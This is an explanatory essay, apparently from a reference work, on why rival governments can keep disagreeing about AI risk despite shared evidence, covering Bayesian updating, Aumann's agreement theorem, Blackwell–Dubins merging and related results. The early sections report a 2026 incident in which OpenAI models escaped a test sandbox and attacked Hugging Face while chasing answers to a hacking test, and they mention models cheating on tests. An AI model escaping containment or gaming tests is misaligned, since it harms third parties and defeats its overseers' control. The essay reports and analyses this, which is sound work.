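# Persistent disagreement about AI risk despite shared evidence from accidents

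## How two governments can read the same accident differently

Governments learn how dangerous a technology is partly from its accidents. After a reactor meltdown or an airliner crash, investigators publish their findings, and officials in any country can read them. An AI *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm that its operators did not intend. Two governments racing each other to build more capable AI can watch the same incidents for years and still disagree about how dangerous the race is. Secrecy or bad faith may explain some of that disagreement, but two observers can stay far apart even when they see identical evidence and reason from it without error.

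In July 2026 OpenAI (2026), the American company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed a security incident on its website. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the company's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both the American and Chinese governments could read the disclosure. In September CP24's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reported President Donald Trump as saying that "very negative forces" were bringing up things about AI that won't happen. At talks in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two approaches as contrasting.

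### Priors, likelihood ratios and log-odds

The disputed claim, H, is that continued racing ends in a catastrophe through loss of control over AI. Nobody can observe directly whether H is true until it is too late to act on the answer, so each government has to judge it from incidents, which are only indirect evidence.

The probability an observer gives H before seeing an incident is the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. What links them is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the incident is if H is true than if H is false. If an observer thinks that a breakout of a certain severity has a 60 percent chance of happening in a given year when H is true and a 20 percent chance when H is false, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence E, is simplest in terms of odds:

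$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

In a hypothetical rivalry, State 1 starts with a probability of 0.1 for H (odds of 1 to 9), and State 2 starts with 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1). Both give every incident a likelihood ratio of 3. After one incident, State 1's probability is 0.25 (odds of 3 to 9), and State 2's is about 0.96 (odds of 27 to 1).

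Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The *log-odds* of H are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of H, so a probability of 0.1 becomes −2.20, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes +2.20. Each incident adds ln 3, about 1.10, to both states' log-odds.

| Incidents seen | State 1: probability | State 1: log-odds | State 2: probability | State 2: log-odds | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
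|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.900 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.964 | 3.30 | 0.71 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.988 | 4.39 | 0.49 | 4.39 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.996 | 5.49 | 0.25 | 4.39 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.999 | 6.59 | 0.10 | 4.39 |

Each incident adds the same amount to both states' log-odds of catastrophe, so the gap between their log-odds never changes, and State 1 is always exactly four incidents behind State 2. Their probabilities converge only because the evidence outweighs both priors and pushes both probabilities toward 1, where the remaining disagreement is easy to miss. After four incidents, State 1 still sees a one in ten chance that the race ends without catastrophe, while State 2 sees a chance of about one in 730.

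The table also assumes that, given whether H is true or false, each incident is independent of the others. If four breakouts happened through the same flawed software, an observer who had seen the first would expect the other three whether or not H were true, so their likelihood ratios would be close to 1. Both states' probabilities for H would then rise more slowly, but the gap between them in log-odds would not change as long as both states discounted the repeats equally.

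### Two accounts of why incidents happen

The rivals may also disagree about what an incident means. An observer's *failure model* is its account of how incidents arise, and it determines the likelihood ratio the observer gives each one. For example, both states might start with a prior of 0.5. If State 2 gives an incident a ratio of 3 and State 1 gives it a ratio of 1/2, State 2 moves up to 0.75 and State 1 moves down to 0.33. This opens a gap of 1.79 in log-odds, and each further incident they read this way adds another 1.79.

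Two failure models dominate the argument over the 2026 breakouts. On the *misalignment account*, incidents come from the goals an AI system has learned, and they get worse as systems grow more capable. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked in Booth's article what to expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain one at this level. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains how such goals arise. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to complete long tasks, and the later training instils goals tied to success at the task. The model at OpenAI was trying to get a good score on a hacking test and went after the answers on someone else's servers. It was in a sense only doing what its makers had told it to, and the essay's author had always expected misalignment to look like this.

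On the *security account*, incidents result from weak isolation, bad configuration or human error, all of which ordinary engineering can fix. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted programs) are "notoriously insecure", and that OpenAI had never truly sealed this one because it was connected to a service for downloading software. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blames the company for neglecting basic practices that could have prevented the incident, and regards talk of machine intent as a convenient excuse.

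How could anyone get a ratio *below* 1 out of a breakout? Khlaaf's version doesn't obviously lead there. If a badly built sandbox is equally likely in a doomed race and a survivable one, the ratio is 1 and the observer stays put. It takes a further belief, that small failures come to light early and lead to lasting repairs. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) comes close to supplying it. The commentary compares the breakout with the Morris worm, a graduate student's runaway program that disabled roughly a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the founding of the first computer emergency response team. Accidents that investigators can understand are on this view "a gift". An observer who thinks that survivable races are the ones with many such early lessons can take a breakout as mildly good news. (The sociologist Charles Perrow, who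 coined the phrase "normal accident", used it to suggest that society might redesign or abandon some technologies.)

The misalignment account does not guarantee a large ratio either. Astral Codex Ten calls the incident unsurprising, since models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers. Someone who had already taken those facts into account learns less from the breakout.

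The two camps largely agree on the facts. The same essay acknowledges that the model was taking a hacking test, that OpenAI had switched off some of its guardrails and that the company may have botched the test environment. The camps disagree about whether competent engineering will still be able to contain systems that nobody has built yet. Khlaaf used to audit nuclear plants, whose operators often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, and by that standard AI companies have barely tried to contain their models. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to patch the holes it finds, but that nobody can patch everything a creative AI can do. The July 2026 breakout fits both views, because the containment was poor and the model was good at getting out.

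### Forecasts, causes and policy

Because one incident can fit both accounts, "agreeing about AI risk" can mean agreeing on what will happen next, on why accidents happen, or on what to do. Two observers may agree on any one of these without agreeing on the others.

Hobbhahn fears further breakouts, and the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary also expects them and even welcomes them. The two could therefore make the same forecast for next year's incidents but disagree about the cause. A shared forecast for the next year or two does not settle H, which concerns where the failures eventually lead. The best-known mathematical result on this subject, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions, is about forecasts of future evidence.

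People can also agree on policy without agreeing on causes. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese state news agency, attributed the incidents to technical errors and perhaps commercial hype, and called for stronger safety regulation in either case. Someone who attributes the incidents to misalignment could support the same call. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and neither had to adopt the other's view of the danger.

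It is more worrying when governments recognize the danger and still refuse to slow down. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, described a Chinese minister who warned of six principal risks from AI while his government rejected calls for a slowdown. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model of two states. In one case, both accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin, but they race anyway because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe.

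### Aumann's agreement theorem

A famous theorem seems to rule out this kind of disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have different information. Common knowledge is a strong condition. It requires that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

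Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two people share a prior on which every bias is equally likely. Each privately tosses the coin once; one gets heads, the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are now 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

To prove this, let *P* be the narrowest event that contains the true state of the world and is common knowledge between the two people. *P* divides into pieces, one for each body of information the first person might have. Her posterior for the event *A* is common knowledge, so it is the same number, *q*₁, in every piece, and *q*₁ is therefore also the probability of *A* given *P*. By the same reasoning, the second person's posterior, *q*₂, is the probability of *A* given *P*. The two people share a prior, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal.

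That last step fails if the priors differ, because *q*₁ is then the probability of *A* given *P* under the first person's prior and *q*₂ is the same probability under the second person's, so the two can differ. Unlike Aumann's people, who share a prior but have different information, State 1 and State 2 have different priors and the same information, since every incident is public. If State 1 announces 0.1 and State 2 announces 0.9, each can fully believe that the other is sincere without learning anything about AI.

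The theorem also doesn't apply to the governments that both started at 0.5 and then disagreed about what an incident meant. In Aumann's setting, a prior covers every possible state of the world, including the evidence that turns up in it. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that people who share such a prior would also agree on how to weigh evidence. Two observers with different likelihood ratios therefore have different priors, even if they start with the same probability for H.

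More discussion works well for people who share a prior. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis's result that two such people will agree after a limited number of rounds if they keep announcing their current probabilities. Aaronson showed that they need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to come within a margin ε of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for a lasting, open disagreement between honest, careful reasoners, and Aaronson concludes that attention has to return to where the priors came from.

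Some theorists doubt that rational priors can differ. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If Harsanyi is right, the gap between 0.1 and 0.9 comes from earlier experience that the two governments did not share, and they could in principle close it by talking. Aumann was less sure. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities, and that systematic errors of judgement might explain this. He also assumed that the two parties trust what they tell each other, which rivals seldom do. The Xinhua analysis quoted experts who suspected that the American companies' disclosures also served as advertising, and a government that sees a rival's warnings that way has little reason to revise its estimate.

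### What it means for a state to believe something

State 1 and State 2 each have a single probability for H, but real states consist of leaders, agencies and firms that don't all say the same thing. China's cyberspace regulator said in its 2024 safety framework that future AI might replicate itself and seek power, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about a different hazard, the threat that advanced American models pose to Chinese infrastructure. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson deplored "fear-mongering" the next day. This came after the head of Anthropic had called for a slower pace and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed with him. All three run major American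 AI companies, but the US president said that same weekend that the fears would not come true.

The average of several agencies' probabilities does not generally update as a single observer's would. Suppose one agency gives hypothesis H a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, for an average of 0.5. After an incident with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of H, their probabilities rise to 0.25 and 0.96, and the average rises to 0.61. A single observer who started at 0.5 would have reached 0.75. Anyone tracking the average would think the government had reacted too little, although both agencies updated correctly. Averaging log-odds instead removes the discrepancy, since the mean rises from 0 to 1.10, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.75. However, it is hard to see why a government's internal politics should follow that formula.

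It is more practical to attribute the belief to whoever decides the matter at hand. State 1's 0.1 then means the probability its AI policymakers act on. A state's belief can therefore change without new evidence, when an election or a reshuffle puts different people in charge.

These people rarely publish their probability of H, and it is hard for outsiders to infer it from policy because a decision to race also depends on the stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which a limited disaster may lead the players to raise their probability of catastrophe but hardly changes the pressure to deploy first. An outsider who sees only that a government kept racing after an incident therefore cannot tell how much, if at all, it revised its view of H.

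## When shared evidence must bring agreement: the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory in which every probability is somebody's personal opinion. Critics asked how science could then be objective. According to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard (1917–1971)*, he held that people with different priors would reach the same posterior after a long enough run of shared observations. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of the 1954 book, Savage (1972) considered a series of events with an unknown underlying rate, such as tosses of a bent coin. Before the first toss, an observer can be very sure that they will eventually assign nearly all of their probability to rates close to the true one. The exception is an observer who starts out virtually certain that the rate lies outside some range, because no amount of evidence can alter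 that opinion.

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart quote Savage and two colleagues, who wrote in 1963 that this merging of divergent opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective. By then Blackwell and Dubins had proved a much more general result.

### The theorem

Suppose two states keep a shared record, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, of whether each week brings a serious AI incident. State 1's opinion is a probability measure P over all the infinite sequences the record could form, and State 2's is another measure, Q. Each measure is a complete forecast, so it assigns a probability to an incident in week 3 and also to incidents eventually stopping for good. Neither measure has to treat the weeks as independent or give each week the same chance of an incident.

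After n weeks, both states condition on what they have seen. The distance between their forecasts is then

$$d_n = \sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right|$$

where A ranges over every event that the rest of the record could settle. This is the *total variation distance*, the size of their disagreement on whichever question divides them most. It is 0 if they agree about everything, and 1 if one state is certain of something that the other rules out.

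The theorem's main condition is that Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that Q(A) = 0 whenever P(A) = 0. State 1 must therefore give positive probability to every event that State 2 does. Blackwell and Dubins proved that dₙ then goes to 0 with Q-probability 1, so State 2 is certain that the two forecasts will merge. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, State 1 is certain of this too.

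Blackwell and Dubins explain that the two opinions "become and remain close", within the same margin for every event (quoted in Parmigiani, 2012, *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*). In Parmigiani's summary, rational agents will agree if they have enough common data and are "not too opinionated".

The philosopher Clark Glymour complained that a related theorem shows only that a rational observer is sure of finding the truth, not that the observer will find it. Likewise, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem shows only that the observers are sure their opinions will merge. If the actual record belongs to a set of sequences that both states gave probability zero, the theorem doesn't guarantee merging.

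### Why it is true

The proof follows a single number, the ratio of the probability that State 2 gave to the record so far to the probability that State 1 gave it:

$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

By State 1's reckoning, this ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The next observation x multiplies it by Q(x | past)/P(x | past). Averaging over x with State 1's own probabilities gives

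$$\sum_x P(x \mid \text{past}) \; Z_n \, \frac{Q(x \mid \text{past})}{P(x \mid \text{past})} = Z_n \sum_x Q(x \mid \text{past}) = Z_n$$

A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*, and a martingale that never goes below zero settles down to a limit with probability 1. Call the limit Z∞. Under absolute continuity, Z∞ is the ratio for the whole infinite record, and Zₙ is State 1's best estimate of it after n weeks. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, derives from this an exact formula for the distance:

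$$d_n = \frac{E_P\big[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\big]}{2 Z_n}$$

The numerator goes to zero because the estimate converges to its target. (The full proof caps the very large values of Z∞ and handles the excess separately.) The denominator does not go to zero, because the records on which the limit is 0 have probability zero under State 2. The distance therefore goes to zero.

Intuitively, as long as the two forecasts differ noticeably, new observations keep moving the ratio up or down. So once the ratio has settled, the forecasts can't differ much about the future.

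### Two forecasters of the same incidents

For a worked case, take a pair of priors from QuantEcon's lecture and apply them to incidents. Both states think that every week has the same unknown chance r of an incident. State 1 is an optimist whose prior for r has density 8(1 − r)⁷, which makes an incident in the first week 1/9 likely. State 2's density is 8r⁷, which makes it 8/9 likely. After n weeks, k of them with incidents, Bayes' rule gives these forecasts for the next week:

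$$\text{State 1: } \frac{k+1}{n+9} \qquad\qquad \text{State 2: } \frac{k+8}{n+9}$$

The gap between them is 7/(n + 9), however many incidents occur. The table shows the case where one week in five has an incident.

| Weeks seen | Weeks with an incident | State 1: next week | State 2: next week | Gap for next week | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
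| 10 | 2 | 0.158 | 0.526 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.186 | 0.305 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.196 | 0.230 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.199 | 0.206 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Both gaps shrink toward zero, but the one in the last column shrinks much more slowly. After 200 weeks the states almost agree about next week, but they still disagree about whether fewer than 21 percent of all future weeks will bring an incident. State 1 gives this a probability of about 0.70, and State 2 about 0.25. The theorem covers questions of this kind too, but it doesn't limit how long agreement can take.

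Both priors in this example spread their probability smoothly over all possible rates, so each gives probability zero to a rate of *exactly* one in five. If that is the true rate, then, as QuantEcon points out, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply, and the two states' agreement follows instead from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The states also merge only with each other, not with the true process. Anyone who knew that process would be certain that the long-run share of incident weeks is exactly one fifth. Both states always give that zero probability, even though their forecasts for the next week approach the right number.

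### What merging leaves open

The theorem covers only forecasts, so two states' forecasts can merge completely while the states still disagree about causes. Suppose the misalignment account and the security account imply the same chance of an incident in every future week, and State 1 gives the misalignment account a probability of 0.1 while State 2 gives it 0.9. Their forecasts are identical from the first day, and no week's news changes either state's probability for the misalignment account.

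Liang uses the example of a coin to show that agreeing about future tosses is different from learning the coin's bias. A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 covers learning the bias. It requires *identification*, which means that different hypotheses must predict different long-run patterns of evidence. An observer's posterior then concentrates on the true value, except possibly for a set of values to which the prior gave probability zero. Liang warns that this exception matters more than it seems to, because an observer who is certain from the start that the value is 0 satisfies the theorem trivially but never learns any other value. Even a little uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence can also prevent agreement on causes.

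Merging also doesn't have to be steady. In one of QuantEcon's examples, State 1 thinks five possible cases are equally likely, while State 2 gives them probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance between their beliefs is 0.2. A first observation reveals whether the truth is among the first two cases or the last three, and a second reveals which case is true. State 2 should expect the distance to rise to 0.233 after the first observation, then drop to zero after the second. So a government can't conclude that the theorem has failed just because disagreement widens after an incident.

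Blackwell and Dubins cautioned that only forecasts that take the record into account have to merge, a point Parmigiani also reproduces. If two people are unsure which of two coins is being tossed and never look at the results, their forecasts of tosses far in the future stay as far apart as they were at the start. Publishing incident reports therefore won't change the forecasts of a government that doesn't read them.

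The theorem also assumes that both observers learn each observation for certain, which is a strong assumption when the evidence is a company's own account of its failures. In *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, Stewart and Nielsen describe an extension by the philosopher Simon Huttegger to evidence that observers only partly believe. The extension needs extra conditions, including that both observers end up equally confident in each piece of evidence. If Washington believes a company's disclosure but Beijing half suspects it is advertising, they don't meet this condition.

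Another extension is more encouraging for states whose agencies disagree. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that if any finite number of priors agree about what is possible, they all merge, along with every weighted average of them. A government that starts out divided can therefore expect its agencies' forecasts to come together in the same way as those of two states.

### When one state rules out what the other allows

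Absolute continuity fails most simply when two people are certain of different things. In QuantEcon's version, one is sure that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and the other is sure it does so 75 percent of the time. Neither learns anything from the tosses, so their forecasts for the next toss stay 0.45 apart and the total variation distance stays at 1.

Real governments are seldom that stubborn, but the theorem can also fail for observers who seem open to evidence. Suppose there is an incident every month until engineers fix the underlying problem, and none afterwards. State 1 holds a strong version of the security account. It is certain that a fix will come eventually but unsure when, and gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) that there is still no fix after n months. State 2 gives a probability of one half to State 1's view, including its probabilities for when the fix will come,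 and one half to the incidents never stopping.

State 1 has not ruled out any report it could ever receive. It considers a hundred straight months of incidents unlikely (about 1 percent) but possible. It gives probability zero only to the claim that incidents go on forever, which no finite record can confirm, but this is enough to stop the theorem from applying.

| Straight months of incidents | State 1: incident next month | State 2: incident next month | State 1: incidents never stop | State 2: incidents never stop |
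|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.929 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 0.984 | 0.9997 | 0 | 0.98 |

With each bad month, the two states agree more closely about the next month and disagree more about the long run. State 1 keeps concluding that the fix is taking longer than it expected, while State 2 concludes that no fix is coming. The total variation distance (the difference between the last two columns) rises from 0.5 toward 1.

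In 1994, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named the partial agreement in this example *weak merging*. It means that two observers' forecasts converge for the next period, or for any fixed number of periods ahead, but not necessarily for the whole infinite future. In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2008) similarly distinguishes one-step-ahead forecasting from the infinite horizon of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

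Weak merging is enough for deciding how many investigators to hire next year, but not for judging where the race ends. The two states in the table could publish almost identical annual forecasts for decades while still disagreeing about the end of the race, and anyone who checked only those forecasts would miss the disagreement.

Kalai and Lehrer also proved that full merging requires absolute continuity. An observer who is certain that the forecasts will merge must be facing someone who rules out nothing that the observer thinks possible. Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens in between, when the condition holds only in part. Any measure Q splits into two pieces,

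$$Q = \delta\, Q_a + (1-\delta)\, Q_s$$

where Qₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and Qₛ is certain of some event to which P gives probability zero. The weight δ measures how far the condition holds. Nielsen and Stewart assume that State 1 gives some probability to every finite record that State 2 thinks possible, and that the evidence eventually settles every question at issue. Their *consensus-or-polarization law* is then that State 2 must give probability δ to complete merging and 1 − δ to the distance going all the way to 1. No other outcome has positive probability. The two can't settle at a distance of 0.6, for instance, or drift back and forth forever.

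To see why, suppose a coin with bias δ decides whether Qₐ or Qₛ is the right piece of Q. If it is Qₐ, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. If it is Qₛ, something will happen to which State 1 gave probability zero, and conditioning never raises a probability from zero.

In the example with the fix, δ is one half, so State 2 expects the two governments to end up either agreeing or totally opposed, with even odds. State 1 is certain that they will agree, because State 2 rules out nothing that State 1 thinks possible. Both governments can therefore be sincere and reason without error when one proposes waiting for more evidence and the other doubts that it will settle the argument.

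### Beliefs that no data can reach, and experts who bluff

The proof relies on *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Most mathematicians take it for granted, but Savage's axioms for rational choice do not require it. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, showed that without it two observers can satisfy those axioms, meet the absolute continuity condition and still disagree forever.

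Their example, simplified and put in terms of incidents, has a pessimist who is certain that incidents will never stop. A doubter gives that a probability of one half and gives the other half to a fix that arrives *someday*, but gives zero to its arriving in any particular month. Both expect incidents every month, so neither learns anything when they occur, and the two stay one half apart on whether incidents will ever stop. The consensus-or-polarization law rules out such a stalemate for countably additive beliefs. The doubter's belief resembles a familiar kind of optimism, in which a solution is expected eventually but never by any particular date. Under countable additivity, an optimist has to divide the probability of a fix among actual dates, so each date that passes without one counts against their optimism.

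Pomatto and colleagues connected this to the question of whether a test can expose someone who is only pretending to be an expert. A tester announces a rule for rejecting forecasts, and the expert then states a probability for every possible future. The rule must be fair, meaning that an honest, informed expert is very likely to pass. If the expert may state any belief that satisfies Savage's axioms, then someone who knows nothing can pass every fair test with high probability, whatever happens, by drawing a forecast at random from a suitable distribution.

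Restricting the expert to beliefs for which Blackwell and Dubins's conclusion holds changes the result. The tester can pick one possible future in advance. For each forecast the expert might state, the tester finds an opening stretch of that future which the forecast makes very improbable, and rejects the forecast if that stretch occurs. An honest expert is unlikely to fail, and for every bluffer there is some finite record that would expose them. This protection is modest, because the bluffer may well pass if events go differently. Whether opinions merge also matters to the tester only when experts may be dishonest, since a tester can reject honest experts' bad forecasts either way. But much of what governments hear about AI risk comes from companies and rivals with something to gain, so governments cannot assume honesty.

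### Do reasonable governments rule nothing out?

One defence of the theorem is that absolute continuity is a very weak assumption. On this view, only a dogmatist gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so two reasonable governments will easily satisfy it.

This is a good argument when the list of possibilities is finite. Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico, whom Nielsen and Stewart quote, suggested in 1999 that this is why the assumption became so popular, and warned against applying the intuition to infinite sequences. There are uncountably many of those, and no probability measure can give each one a positive probability. Every government has to give probability zero to a great many events, so the question is whether two governments' choices of those events are compatible. There is also no neutral standard they could both adopt, because in spaces this large no single measure gives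 positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some other measure.

A weaker requirement, that a government give some probability to the neighborhood of every possible process, can also fall short. David Freedman showed in 1963 that when each observation can take infinitely many values, an observer can meet this requirement and still become certain of something false. In 1986, he and Persi Diaconis found that the same problem arises in an ordinary-looking statistical task, estimating the center of a distribution when the shape of the measurement errors is also unknown.

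How far apart two governments seem is also a poor guide to whether they meet the condition. Nielsen and Stewart point out that two governments can meet it while giving some event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but not if they give it probabilities of one in a million and exactly zero. The philosopher John Earman considered the idea that agreeing on which events have zero probability is part of what makes a group a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make the condition true by definition, when the open question is whether real communities meet it. It is even less obvious that two rival governments do.

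Still, the defence has some merit, because a government can give some weight to the particular process its rival believes in, even though it can't do so for every conceivable process. If State 1 replaces P with a mixture of 99 percent P and 1 percent Q, it no longer rules out anything that State 2 thinks possible. If State 2 likewise mixes 1 percent of P into Q, both can be certain that their forecasts will merge. In the example with the fix, suppose State 1 initially gives a probability of 1 percent to incidents that never stop. That probability rises to 12 percent after 12 straight months of incidents, 38 percent after 60 and 55 percent after 120.

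No rule of probability obliges a government to make that concession, and Nielsen and Stewart see no good reason to count it as part of rationality. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has made it. In September, President Trump said that the feared things won't happen. If he literally meant that their probability is zero, no evidence could change his mind, but politicians often say "won't" when they mean "probably won't". The theorem can apply to him only if he meant "probably won't".

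## Why slight doubt about what accidents mean can undo agreement

If neither government rules out anything the other thinks possible, their forecasts of future incidents will converge, but their probabilities for H, the claim that continued racing ends in catastrophe, may stay far apart. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that such disagreement can last even when two observers see the same endless run of public evidence, update by Bayes' rule and are almost certain how to interpret the evidence. Each observer can still be nearly sure of learning the truth and nearly sure that the other will not learn it.

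### Two hypotheses and an uncertain yardstick

In the model, applied to AI, H is either true or false. Investigators examine every incident and publish a finding that blames either the system's learned goals or human error. Both governments accept every finding, but they are uncertain how often investigators would blame learned goals if H were true, and how often if it were false. This uncertainty is called *model uncertainty*. As incidents accumulate, each government learns about H and about what the findings mean at the same time.

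The standard model leaves this doubt out. For instance, everyone might know that investigators will blame learned goals for 70 percent of incidents if H is true and 30 percent if it is false. Each such finding multiplies the odds of H by 7/3, and each finding of human error divides them by 7/3. If investigators blame learned goals for more than half of all incidents in the long run, both governments become certain of H, whatever their priors.

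Acemoglu and colleagues object to how the standard model handles surprises. Liang illustrates the problem with a record in which every observation points the same way. A government certain of the 70 percent figure would treat such a record as a fluke. If 100 incidents were all traced to learned goals, the probability of that record would be about 3 in 10 quadrillion even if H were true. Yet the government would be surer of H than ever, and would still expect human error to cause 30 percent of future incidents.

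To avoid this, Acemoglu and colleagues make a *full-support assumption*. Let ρ be the long-run share of incidents that investigators trace to learned goals. Each government has one probability density for ρ if H is true, f_H, and another if H is false, f_not H. Both densities are continuous, finite and above zero everywhere. A government may therefore think a share of 20 percent is very unlikely if H is true, but it can't rule that share out.

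Their Lemma 1 then gives the belief that each government ends up with:

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{whole record})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{whole record})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{f_H(\rho)}{f_{\text{not } H}(\rho)}$$

This is Bayes' rule for a single piece of evidence, the number ρ. Suppose the record contains n incidents, k of them traced to learned goals. The probability of this record under each hypothesis is the average of p^k(1 − p)^(n−k) over the government's density for the share p under that hypothesis. As n grows, that expression becomes concentrated around p = ρ, so the ratio of the two probabilities approaches the ratio of the two densities at ρ.

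In the standard model, the evidence for the right answer grows without limit and eventually outweighs any prior. When governments have slight doubts about what accidents mean, even an endless record has a finite likelihood ratio, so the prior always affects the conclusion. Two governments with different priors agree in the end only if their density ratios happen to offset the difference exactly.

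### Rivals who expect 70 and 72 percent

Suppose State 1 has a prior of 1/3 for H and State 2 has a prior of 2/3. State 1 expects investigators to blame learned goals for about 70 percent of incidents if H is true and about 30 percent if it is false. State 2 expects 72 and 28 percent. Each state spreads 99.9 percent of its belief evenly over a band one percentage point wide, centered on its expected figure, so State 1's band if H is true runs from 69.5 to 70.5 percent. Each spreads the remaining 0.1 percent evenly over all shares from 0 to 100 percent, to allow for the possibility that the findings reveal nothing about H.

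The density is 0.001 + 0.999/0.01 = 99.901 inside a band and 0.001 outside it. If the long-run share is 0.70, State 1's likelihood ratio is 99.901/0.001 = 99,901, which raises its odds on H from 1:2 to about 50,000:1. For State 2, 0.70 lies outside both bands, so the density is 0.001 whether H is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its probability for H stays at 2/3.

| Long-run share traced to learned goals | State 1: likelihood ratio | State 1: final probability of H | State 2: likelihood ratio | State 2: final probability of H | Gap |
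|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1 | 0.333 | 1/99,901 | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 1/99,901 | 0.000005 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 99,901 | 0.99998 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| 0.72 | 1 | 0.333 | 99,901 | 0.999995 | 0.67 |

The gap starts at 0.33, and no possible record makes it noticeably smaller. State 2 learns nothing from a share of 0.70, though this is close to the 0.72 it expected, because an endless record reveals the share exactly and State 2 was almost certain that the share would be at least 0.715 if H were true. The record shows that State 2's failure model was wrong, so State 2 concludes that the findings are uninformative, the only possibility it had left.

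This is consistent with the merging theorem. If the share is 0.70, both governments end up forecasting that investigators will trace 70 percent of future incidents to learned goals. But they can't identify whether H is true, because a share of 70 percent can also arise when H is false, if learned goals cause most incidents anyway. Further incidents don't help distinguish the two cases. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) says that models where Bayesians' beliefs diverge usually include this kind of doubt about a second question beside the disputed one, but it also shows that beliefs can diverge without it.

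Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) make the same point in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier version of the work, using the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They point out that correctly forecasting how often news about the weapons would appear would not have settled the dispute. People who believed the weapons existed presumably took contrary reports from inspectors and journalists as signs of bias.

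### Expecting to learn, and expecting the other side to fail

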